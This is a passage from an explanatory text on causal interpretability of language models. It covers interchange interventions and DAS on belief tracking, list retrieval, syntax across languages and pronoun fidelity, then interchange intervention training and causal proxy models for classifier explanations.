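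The researchers used a base in which the character in the question can't see the other one, so the answer is "unknown", and a source in which that character can. Swapping only the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink at layers 10 to 23. Swapping only the later tokens (the question and the start of the answer) worked after layer 31. Neither swap worked between layers 24 and 31, but swapping both together worked at every layer from about 10 onwards.

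The proposed explanation is that changing only the pointer or only the address stops the two from matching. This is plausible, but the same results could arise if the information moved to the later tokens over several layers, so that in some layers neither set of tokens held all of it. The evidence for this third lookback is therefore weaker than for the other two. The payload is also uncertain. The swaps worked less well when the researchers blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, so they speculate that the payload is the ordering ID of the character being watched.

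### Other models and more natural stories

The experiments on whole vectors gave the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. Qwen also solved longer stories with three characters, three objects and three states when the characters couldn't see each other, and it appeared to use the same two lookbacks. None of the three models could reliably solve these longer stories when one character could see another, so there was no successful behaviour to explain.

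BigToM, an existing dataset of more varied stories, allowed only some of the experiments. In one, the base answer was "almond milk", the second of two possible states, and the source answer was "thrilling plot", the first state in an unrelated story. Replacing the base's pointer with the source's made Llama-3-70B answer "oat milk", the first state in the base. The swap worked at layers similar to those for CausalToM.

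| Swap in Llama-3-70B | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, giving the other state in the base | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| Final token, giving the source's answer | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 | up to 17 |
| Later tokens only | after 31 | after 26 |

However, the model stored the pointer in quite different subspaces for the two datasets. A subspace learned from stories about drinks may therefore help little in finding the pointer elsewhere, even if the model goes through the same steps. The researchers describe the BigToM results as preliminary.

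### Three ways to find an entry in a longer list

In a story with only two drinks, the second is also the last, and a swap can change the answer to only one other drink. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether retrieval by position still works in lists of up to 20 groups of things that belong together, such as Ann and pie. They compared three mechanisms, which differ in what the final token holds just before the model retrieves the answer.

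- The positional mechanism holds the number of the group, such as "second", and returns the answer from that group.
- The lexical mechanism holds the word in the question, such as "Ann", and returns whatever goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism holds a pointer to the answer's own token, such as "pie", and returns that word if it is in the text.

In the reflexive mechanism, the model finds an entity by following a stored pointer to it. Attention in these models works only backwards, so in "Tim loves tea", information about tea can't reach the earlier token "Tim". A later token therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for a name labelled "tea". Instead, the model can store a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea". When the question is "Who loves tea?", the word "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer, and the final token follows it back to "Tim".

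### One swap, three predictions

All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of inputs that distinguish them. In one pair, the base input says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The answer is tea. The source input says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The answer is pie.

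| Mechanism | What the final token takes from the source | Answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The number of Ann's group, the second | jam |
| Lexical | The word "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

"Pie" is also the source's answer, so if the model produces it after the swap, the final token may have held the answer itself rather than a pointer. The researchers therefore also tested sources whose answer was a word missing from the base, such as "cod". Swapping the final token at the last layer before retrieval did not make Gemma-2 2B answer with the missing word, but swapping it at the next layer did. The model can evidently produce a word that isn't in the base, so at the earlier layer the token must have held a pointer that matched nothing in the base.

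The researchers also blocked attention from the words in the question to earlier parts of the text. For a question like "What is in Box Q?", where the object comes before the box in the text, the model should need the reflexive pointer stored at the earlier mention of Box Q. Blocking attention to that mention and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. For a question like "Which box is the ball in?", the lexical mechanism needs only the word "ball", which is already in the question. Accuracy stayed at 90% even when they blocked attention from that word to every object and box in the list.

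### Position fades in the middle

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. One was about objects in boxes, and the other was about musicians, their style of music and their instruments. They also tested two of the models, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, on eight other tasks.

The pattern was similar throughout. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself when the source's position was at the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2 2B. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the predicted position. So the model still had some information about position, but it was too imprecise to identify a single group.

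In the middle of the list, the other two mechanisms became more important. The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, as in "Who loves pie?", and mainly on the lexical one when the answer came last. This fits the argument about attention, because a word at the end of a group can carry information about the words before it.

Longer lists also contain more text, which might have been the real cause. To check, the researchers added irrelevant sentences to shorter lists until they contained as much text as the lists of 20. The padding changed the results little, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words.

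### Combining the three mechanisms

Since no single mechanism explained the answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three into one causal model. It gives each group i in a list of n groups a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. In the example with Ann, these are groups 2, 1 and 3. The positional term is a bell curve centred on i_P, so neighbouring groups also receive some support. The other two terms each add to the score of exactly one group. The width of the bell curve depends on the position in the list:

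$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower towards the end. The softmax function turns the scores into a probability for each possible answer.

With 20 groups, there are 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. The researchers ran 150 swaps for each combination and averaged the language model's probabilities. They used 70% of these averages to fit the weights and the width, and divided the rest between validation and testing. The combined model has only 44 adjustable parameters, so it can't memorise the data.

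On the music task in Gemma-2 2B, the combined model's agreement with the language model was 0.95. This score measures the similarity between the two models' probabilities (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), where 1 means they are identical. It is often quoted as 95% agreement, but doesn't mean that the combined model correctly predicts 95% of answers. Giving all 20 groups the same probability scores 0.50. Each comparison uses an average over 150 swaps, so a high score shows that the combined model captures the general pattern, but not how well it predicts any single answer.

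The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed or removed parts of the combined model. The columns show the answer's position in its group of three, such as "John", "rock" and "piano".

| Version | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
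| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All three, but with position exact | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The researchers emphasise that the full model scores 0.95, while exact position alone, which they call the prevailing view, averages 0.44. That comparison makes the positional account look worse than it is. Position alone averages 0.76 when modelled as a bell curve, so much of the problem was the assumption that the network identifies the position exactly. Position is also the only one of the three mechanisms whose removal greatly lowers the score in every column.

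The same approach gave scores of 0.92 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B on the music task and for both models on a similar sports task. The combined model therefore describes two fairly small models well on two tasks. The evidence for the larger models comes from the swap experiments, which show the same general pattern but don't test the formula.

### Adding irrelevant text

Real documents rarely consist of 20 similar clauses in a row, so the researchers inserted sentences with nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. The balance between the mechanisms in Gemma-2 2B barely changed until the text was about ten times as long.

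With more padding, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more blurred. At 10,000 tokens of padding, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents. This is still a hypothesis, because they measured how answers changed after swaps, not which mistakes the model makes on ordinary documents.

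### How much of the positional account survives

The two studies agree that the final token holds a pointer that attention uses to find the answer, but they differ on what the pointer contains. The belief study describes it as a position in the order, while the later study finds that it also includes the word in the question and a direct reference to the answer.

The length of the lists explains most of this difference. In a story with two characters, each one is either first or last, which is where the positional mechanism works best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every length from 3 to 20 and found that the mechanism's effect on the middle groups declined as the list grew. Li and colleagues found the same division in lists of ten without assuming it, by sorting inputs by which swaps succeeded.

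The drinks experiment was also a poor test for the other mechanisms. After the swap, a reflexive pointer would refer to "tea", which isn't in the base story, so it couldn't affect the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when a pointer has no target in the text, the model uses position instead. The lexical mechanism would have produced "coffee", because Carla has coffee in the base story. Since the answer was consistently "beer", the positional mechanism must have outweighed any lexical one in these short stories.

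"It retrieved the second drink" is therefore still a good explanation of Llama's answer about Carla's cup. We don't know whether it would work for a story with 20 characters, because neither study tested beliefs in lists that long. If belief questions follow the same pattern as the box and music tasks, an explanation for a character in the middle would also need the lexical or reflexive mechanism, because position alone would predict that the model confuses neighbouring characters more often than it would.

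## Explaining grammatical choices and pronouns

Linguists have spent decades working out which property of a sentence determines which word, so a researcher who wants to explain a model's grammar rarely has to invent a hypothesis. Linguists also test their claims with minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one respect, and these are almost ready to use as a base and a source.

The unfinished sentence "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" should continue with "are". The causal model needs only one variable, which records whether the subject is singular or plural. With the first sentence as the base and the second as the source, swapping this variable should change "is" to "are". "Senators" is plural in both sentences, so a network that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would predict "are" for the base even before the swap.

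With such a simple model, the test cannot distinguish a place that holds the subject's number from one that already holds the chosen verb. In the price study, well-chosen pairs could separate a variable from the final answer, but here the subject's number and the verb always change together. The better grammar studies therefore learn a subspace on one kind of sentence and test it on another, where the expected words or even the language may differ.

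### How far a swap moves the odds

IIA records whether a swap produced the predicted answer. Most grammar studies instead measure how far the swap moved the network from the base's word towards the source's, using a log odds ratio that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, introduced. With y_b for the base's word ("is") and y_s for the source's ("are"), the formula is

$$\text{Odds} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{swap}}(y_s \mid b, s)}{p_{\text{swap}}(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

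The first fraction is the odds of "is" over "are" before the swap, and the second is the odds of "are" over "is" afterwards. If "is" starts out 20 times as probable as "are", and the swap makes "are" 10 times as probable as "is", the score is log 200, or about 5.3. A swap with no effect scores 0.

The two measures can disagree. If a swap cuts the preference for "is" from 1,000 to 1 down to 2 to 1, the odds score is 6.2, but the network still answers "is", so the swap counts as a failure under IIA. A swap that reverses a preference of 1.5 to 1 has an odds score of only 0.8, but it counts as a success. The odds score also has no fixed maximum, and it tends to be higher on tasks where the network is more confident before the swap. An average of 8 is a large effect, but it doesn't show how often the answer changed.

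### CausalGym and its arbitrary words

CausalGym is a benchmark for comparing methods for finding grammatical variables. Of its 29 tasks, 28 come from SyntaxGym, an older set of tests for whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Arora and colleagues kept only the grammatical versions, to study how a change in the input changes the correct next word. They ran the tasks on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

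Each of the seven methods gives one direction in the residual stream, and the swap changes only the base's coordinate along that direction. DAS learns its direction from the swaps. A probe gives the direction that best separates groups such as singular and plural subjects. The difference in means is the average activation for one group minus the average for the other, and linear discriminant analysis adjusts this for how the activations vary within each group. Principal components and k-means clustering don't use the labels.

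The researchers also trained each method on control tasks, in which they replaced the two expected words with "dog" and "give". A direction that carries grammatical gender, for example, has no reason to produce these words. Selectivity is the odds score on the real task minus the score on the control task. These are the averages for the largest model:

| Method | Odds | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
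| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| K-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but most of its lead comes from its ability to make the model output almost any word, such as "dog". It also found effects in an untrained model. A high odds score from DAS on the sentences it trained on is therefore weak evidence of a grammatical variable.

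CausalGym can also show where information travels. "Any" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a negation, a question or a similar context. It can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", but if the sentence starts with "The", it should be followed by "some". In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, information about the negation moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. Earlier in training, the information moved more directly to the end of the sentence, and the intermediate steps appeared in distinct stages.

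### Moving a gap from one construction to another

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. If we replace "who" with "that", "liked" needs an object after it, as in "I know that the man liked him". A model given the words up to "liked" should therefore predict a full stop in the "who" sentence and a word like "him" in the "that" sentence.

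*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studies seven such constructions. In each example, the model should predict the last word or punctuation mark.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who the man liked . | I know that the man liked him |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked . | I wonder if the man liked him |
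| Direct question | Who did the man like ? | Did the man like him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked . | It was clear that the man liked the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked . | Actually, the man liked the boy |

According to many linguistic theories, these constructions share an underlying structure. To find out whether a model treats them alike, the researchers used DAS to learn a direction from one construction, such as embedded questions, and applied it unchanged to another, such as clefts. For clefts, the base is "It was clear that the man liked" and the source is "It was the boy that the man liked". If the model uses the same mechanism for both constructions, the swap should make the model expect a full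 stop instead of "the boy".

The experiment had two controls. One was agreement between subject and verb, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The other compared verbs that need no object, like "ran", with verbs that do, like "liked". The expected words in this second control are also a full stop and "him", so a direction that only made full stops more likely would work there too.

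In the main experiment, the researchers trained each direction on all but one construction and tested it on every construction, including the one they had left out. The directions transferred significantly better to the left-out constructions than to either control at every position in the sentence. At the verb, the average score was about 9, and including a construction in the training set changed the best odds score across layers by only about 0.5, which was not statistically significant. The results were similar in all three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

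Matching the type of filler, either a person or a thing, between the training and test sentences mattered much more, and raised the score at the verb by about 4.3. This is surprising, because standard accounts of these constructions don't distinguish "who" from "what". But some of the effect may come from the expected words themselves, since a sentence about a thing continues with "it" instead of "him".

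### Common and rare constructions

Some of the seven constructions contributed more than others. In a collection of 16,622 sentences from the web, Boguraev and colleagues found 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions and 82 direct questions, but only 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalisations. Rare constructions generally received more transfer from the others. The researchers suggest that the model is trained on too few of them to develop separate mechanisms, so it reuses those for common constructions.

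Relative clauses and topicalisation were exceptions. Relative clauses are the most common construction but transferred poorly to others, while topicalisation is rare but received little transfer. The researchers attribute both exceptions to unusual grammar, which they describe using four features they chose themselves, such as the type of filler and whether the construction sits inside a larger phrase. Constructions that shared these features transferred better to each other. But with only seven constructions, it is easy to find features that account for two exceptions.

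Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the experiment on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. The best odds score was 10.56 for a direction trained and tested on direct questions, and 9.79 for one trained and tested on topicalisation. The best scores were lower when a direction trained on one construction was tested on the other, at 7.82 from topicalisation to questions and 6.21 from questions to topicalisation. They had expected better transfer from questions, the more common construction, but found the opposite. This asymmetry disappeared when the model trained for longer, so little can be concluded from it.

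### Does the shared machinery survive new words?

All these sentences come from templates with a limited vocabulary. The most serious challenge to this work comes from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026), which trained DAS on one set of words and templates and tested it on another. The directions DAS found did not carry over to the second set, which suggests that DAS had partly learned the training sentences rather than the grammar.

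They then swapped the whole outputs of attention heads and MLP layers, which involves no training. The results were much the same on familiar and unfamiliar sentences. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the same three attention heads carried information from the filler to the verb in all seven constructions. The conclusion that the constructions share mechanisms is therefore more reliable than the DAS directions that first supported it.

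Strengthening the output of these three heads also improved the model's scores on BLiMP, a standard test of whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Scores on sentences with gaps rose or were already near the maximum. But the model also improved on quantifiers and on some sentences where a phrase separates the subject from its verb, so the heads may do something more general than connect fillers to gaps.

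For negative polarity items, Kumon and Yanaka looked at eight constructions that allow "any" or "ever" and found no shared mechanism. Different components mattered for conditionals and superlatives, for example. This is a useful result because it shows that grouping sentences under one linguistic heading doesn't guarantee that the model will treat them alike. (They adjusted the odds measure for this test. "Some" is only one of many words that could replace "any", so they compared the probability of "any" itself across the two inputs.)

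### A distinction that nobody supplied

Some sentences with gaps sound wrong even though their meaning is clear. "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" is not. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied 33 such phrases with human ratings. They trained DAS on ordinary embedded questions, then swapped activations along the learned directions in these sentences. The swap worked better when a model predicted a gap more strongly, so the models seem to use their ordinary filler-gap mechanism for these sentences but block it to varying degrees.

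The researchers then trained a new direction to turn unacceptable phrases into acceptable ones. To find out what it represented, they ran GPT-2 on 100,000 short extracts from old books and looked at where each fell along the direction. At the acceptable end, "and" tended to join the steps of one event, as in "crept up and stolen". At the other end, "and" joined items in a list, as in "meat and bread". The words "or" and "nor" also appeared at that end.

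The researchers had supplied the acceptable and unacceptable phrases, but not the idea that the model represents two kinds of "and". Linguists had proposed similar distinctions, which makes the idea more plausible. It is still only a hypothesis, since it rests on reading examples, and the direction might instead track something simpler, such as whether the first verb takes an object.

### Subject and verb in fifteen languages

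*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction learned in one language works in another. DAS uses the English pair "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" to learn a single direction that changes "is" to "are". The researchers then apply this direction to "L'uomo vicino alla tavola", with the plural "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" as the source. The verb should change from "è" to "sono" if the model uses the same variable for Italian, but not if the direction encodes only the English verb.

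The tests covered subject-verb agreement in 12 languages, the choice between "he" and "she" in 13, and filler-gap sentences in 7. There were 15 languages in total, including Farsi, Japanese and Korean. The four models had between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters. Two, mGPT and Tiny Aya, were designed for many languages, and the other two were Llama 3.2 models.

Directions transferred between languages in every model and for all three phenomena. The scores were significantly higher than when the researchers used arbitrary expected words or applied the direction to a different phenomenon. They also tested the same sentences with new grammatical expected words, such as "has" and "have". Scores for agreement were still clearly higher than with arbitrary words, but for filler-gap sentences the difference was mostly not significant.

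Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. The researchers measured similarity using a database of each language's syntactic features, recorded by linguists. An increase of one standard deviation in the grammatical distance between two languages was associated with a drop of 0.32 to 1.04 in the odds score, depending on the phenomenon and the position in the sentence. Belonging to the same family, such as Romance or Slavic, explained much less. In mGPT, languages more similar to the rest tended to give and receive more transfer (correlations of 0.59 to 0.85). The amount of training text mattered less consistently.

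The study can't establish whether grammar causes the sharing, because languages with similar grammar also tend to have more related words and more tokens in common. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, though, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

The linguistic categories used in such an experiment limit what it can find. Arabic, which wasn't in the study, has singular and plural forms, and also a dual form for two things. A direction trained on English might work less well in Arabic, but as Boguraev and colleagues point out, that alone wouldn't reveal a third category.

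### Which pronoun belongs to the technician?

If a text calls a technician "they", a model should keep doing so. This is called pronoun fidelity, and models often fail at it once the text mentions another person. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations. In one of its examples, the text calls a technician "they" and then a customer "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician.

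| Hypothesis | What determines the pronoun | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group binding | The pronoun that the text gave the technician | they |
| Recency | The last pronoun in the text | she |
| Stereotype | The pronoun the model associates with technicians | he |

To test the mechanisms, the researchers built three sets of input pairs, each meant to isolate one mechanism, and trained Boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace. The table gives the IIA for each mechanism on its own set. With three pronouns to choose from, guessing would give an IIA of about 0.33. The accuracy columns show how often each model chose the right pronoun without any swap.

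| Model | Accuracy, one person | Accuracy, two people | IIA, binding | IIA, recency | IIA, stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 51% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55% | 43% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70% | 46% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71% | 64% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 43% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

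No mechanism scores highest in every case, and most of the scores are well above chance. Binding is the mechanism that gives the right answer, yet its score is lowest in Gemma, the most accurate model here, and highest in Qwen, which is among the least accurate. Evidently, a high IIA shows that DAS can find a subspace that changes the pronoun as predicted, but it is weak evidence of how much the model relies on that mechanism without intervention.

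The three mechanisms are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. When the researchers tested each subspace on the other sets, the binding and stereotype subspaces behaved similarly, while the recency subspace was distinct. In the binding example, the source mentions only a technician called "she". The swap should produce "she", but so would swapping a part of the model that held the source's final answer.

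### Where the wrong pronouns come from

To see how the mechanisms combine, Trinley and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of all three, much like the combined model for retrieving entities from lists. Its probabilities closely matched those of ten language models after swaps, with similarity scores of 0.915 to 0.995. The researchers describe this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. But versions with only one mechanism already scored between 0.70 and 0.99, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

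Comparing the versions is more informative. Removing binding changed the score very little in most models, while removing both recency and stereotype usually lowered it the most. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the score fell from 0.915 to 0.700. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on the last pronoun and on stereotypes, and that errors occur when these override the pronoun given in the text.

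Experiments on attention heads partly support this. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one head that seemed to copy the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test examples. In OLMo-2-1B, switching off 11 heads that seemed to link the occupation to its pronoun cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off random heads cut it by about 7 points. The binding information clearly matters to OLMo-2-1B, even though the mixture barely needs it.

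"Stereotype" may also be the wrong name for part of what the researchers found. They determined each model's stereotypes by asking it to choose a pronoun for each of 60 occupations without any context. OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for all of them, and Qwen2.5-7B chose "he" for all except nurses. For these two models, it is hard to tell from the data whether they have a stereotype about technicians or a general preference for "he". With two people in the text, Qwen was right 90% of the time when the answer was "he" and 4% when it was "they".

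Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was "they", but only 33% for "he" and 24% for "she". Yet without context it chose "he" for most occupations, so if stereotypes caused its mistakes, we would expect more of them to favour "he". A general preference for "they" when the text is confusing would fit these results better, but that wasn't one of the three hypotheses.

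## Explaining classifiers by training a network to match

The studies so far searched a trained network for an algorithm and usually found only a partial match. Researchers can instead choose the algorithm first and train the network until swaps inside it have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this interchange intervention training. Whereas DAS searches a trained network for the place that matches a variable in the algorithm, here the researcher fixes the place in advance and trains the network's weights.

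### How the training works

The researcher pairs a variable V of the algorithm with a place L in the network. Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Pick a base and a source, and swap V in the algorithm. The algorithm's output is the target.
2. Make the matching swap at L in the network.
3. Compare the network's output with the target, and change the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

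With θ for the network's weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(b,s)} \text{Loss}\big(C^{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_\theta^{L \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where Loss is usually cross-entropy. The weights that come before L affect the output through the runs on both inputs, so each step corrects them twice. If the loss reaches zero over all pairs, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network for that variable. Real training doesn't get that far, so researchers still have to measure IIA on new pairs.

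A network with two units shows what the training changes. Like the network that illustrated DAS, it should output "true" only if its inputs p and q are both true (equal to 1). The units compute 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose we want the first unit to play the role of p and the second the role of q. Take a base where only q is true and a source where only p is true. Swapping in the source's value of p makes both true in the algorithm, so the answer should be "true". But the first unit is 0.45 on the source and the second is 0.5 on the base, and their sum of 0.95 gives "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single training step on this pair raises the two values to about 0.50 and 0.55,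 with small changes elsewhere, and all 32 swaps then succeed. The problem would never have come up in ordinary training on right answers, because no input produces 0.45 in one unit and 0.5 in the other.

### Early tests on digits, commands and entailment

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In one, the input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is 0 to 3, for example, the answer is the top-right digit. The test images included digits in positions where they never appeared in training, such as a 2 at the top right. The algorithm has one variable for each digit, paired with the matching quarter of an early layer.

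| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Test IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary, plus reading each digit from its place | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary, plus new images made by exchanging quarters | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| The same, but without swaps between different positions | 0.1 | 16.9 |

The improvement over ordinary training is very large, but it depends on swaps between positions, such as inserting the activations for a 2 at the bottom left into the top right. These swaps give the network an internal version of the missing combinations. Exchanging quarters of the images themselves worked nearly as well, so most of the gain in accuracy probably comes from training on the missing combinations in some form.

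In the second task, the network follows written commands in a grid world, and the variables include the target object's size, colour and shape. On new combinations involving size, the network produced exactly the right actions 42% of the time after ordinary training and 66% after interchange intervention training. It almost never succeeded when it had to walk in a new direction, scoring 0% and 0.3%. Adding training to predict the variables to interchange intervention training raised the scores to 75% on new size combinations and 15% on new directions.

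The third task was MQNLI, an entailment task with two quantifiers, on which BERT is about 90% accurate after ordinary fine-tuning. Training it to match one variable of the natural-logic tree brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%, provided the variable was assigned to layer 6 or later. Adding artificial examples to ordinary training also gave perfect accuracy, but IIA was very low, so a network can learn to solve the task without learning the structure that would make it explainable.

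### Measuring the effect of a rude waiter

For all three tasks, the researchers knew an algorithm that gives the right answer. There is no such algorithm for turning a restaurant review into a star rating, though it's easy to name concepts that ought to matter. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) introduced a dataset for testing explanations based on such concepts. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing only one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) each time. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five people then labelled each concept in each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the text from one to five stars.

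The researchers illustrate the data with an original four-star review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". Making the waiter friendly raises the rating to five, and making the lobster terrible lowers it to two.

The effect of a concept on a classifier N is the difference between its outputs on the two versions, N(x′) − N(x), where x is the original and x′ the edited review. An explanation method sees only the original and a description of the change, such as "service becomes positive", and has to predict this difference. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and actual effects. Suppose that a classifier and an explanation method give these numbers for the lobster review:

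| Probability of | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Friendly waiter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Actual effect | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Predicted effect | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

The last two rows differ in three places, by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the error is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.24. Predicting no effect would give an error of 0.71.

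In these data, changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. For service, the increases were 1.42 and 0.98 stars, so BERT reacted considerably more strongly to service than people did.

Most of the existing explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested performed worse than a very simple baseline. The baseline finds another review whose concepts match those of the edited version and uses the classifier's output on that review instead.

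### Causal proxy models

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, got much lower errors by training a second network, the proxy, to imitate the classifier. The proxy starts as a copy of the classifier. It learns to match the classifier's output on ordinary reviews and to predict what the classifier would output if one concept changed.

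The method has two versions. The simpler one adds to the review a special token that describes the change. The other uses interchange intervention training and gives each concept its own place in the network, which for BERT is a slice of 192 numbers in the first token's vector at layer 10.

For the lobster review, the base is the version with the rude waiter, and the source can be any review that praises the service, perhaps of a pizzeria. The proxy processes the base with the service slice from the source. The target is the original classifier's output on the rewritten review with the friendly waiter:

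$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(N(x'),\; P^{L_{\text{service}} \leftarrow s}(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy and P is the proxy. The proxy can learn about the friendly waiter only through the service slice, so training pushes information about service into that slice. The pizzeria's food may be awful, so information about food in the slice would tend to increase the loss. After training, explaining a new review requires only a swap with a training review that has the desired service, not a rewritten version of the new review.

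For BERT, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74, and both versions of the proxy reached 0.45. The proxies had the advantage of training on 19,684 pairs of original and rewritten reviews that the earlier methods hadn't used. But when Wu and colleagues gave the same pairs to one of the better earlier methods, its error barely changed (0.73), so extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Because rewritten reviews are expensive, they also tried pairing each review with an existing one that differed in only one concept. With these pairs, the simpler proxy's error was 0.63.

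They also asked GPT-3, a large language model of the time, to rewrite each review, and ran the classifier on the result. When the classifier was GPT-2, this did about as well as the proxy with slices, with an error of 0.43 compared with 0.41. When it was an LSTM, this did better than the proxy, with an error of 0.49 compared with 0.54.

*LIBERTy* (2026) argues that such results are misleading because people and language models both edit a review as little as possible. A test based on human edits therefore measures how well a method imitates human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects. If the waiter had been friendly, the diner might have written an entirely different review. *LIBERTy* aims this objection at edits by language models, but it matters for the proxies too, because their best scores come from training on human edits. The error still measures how well a method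 predicts the classifier's response to a particular rewritten text, but not the effect of better service in the restaurant.

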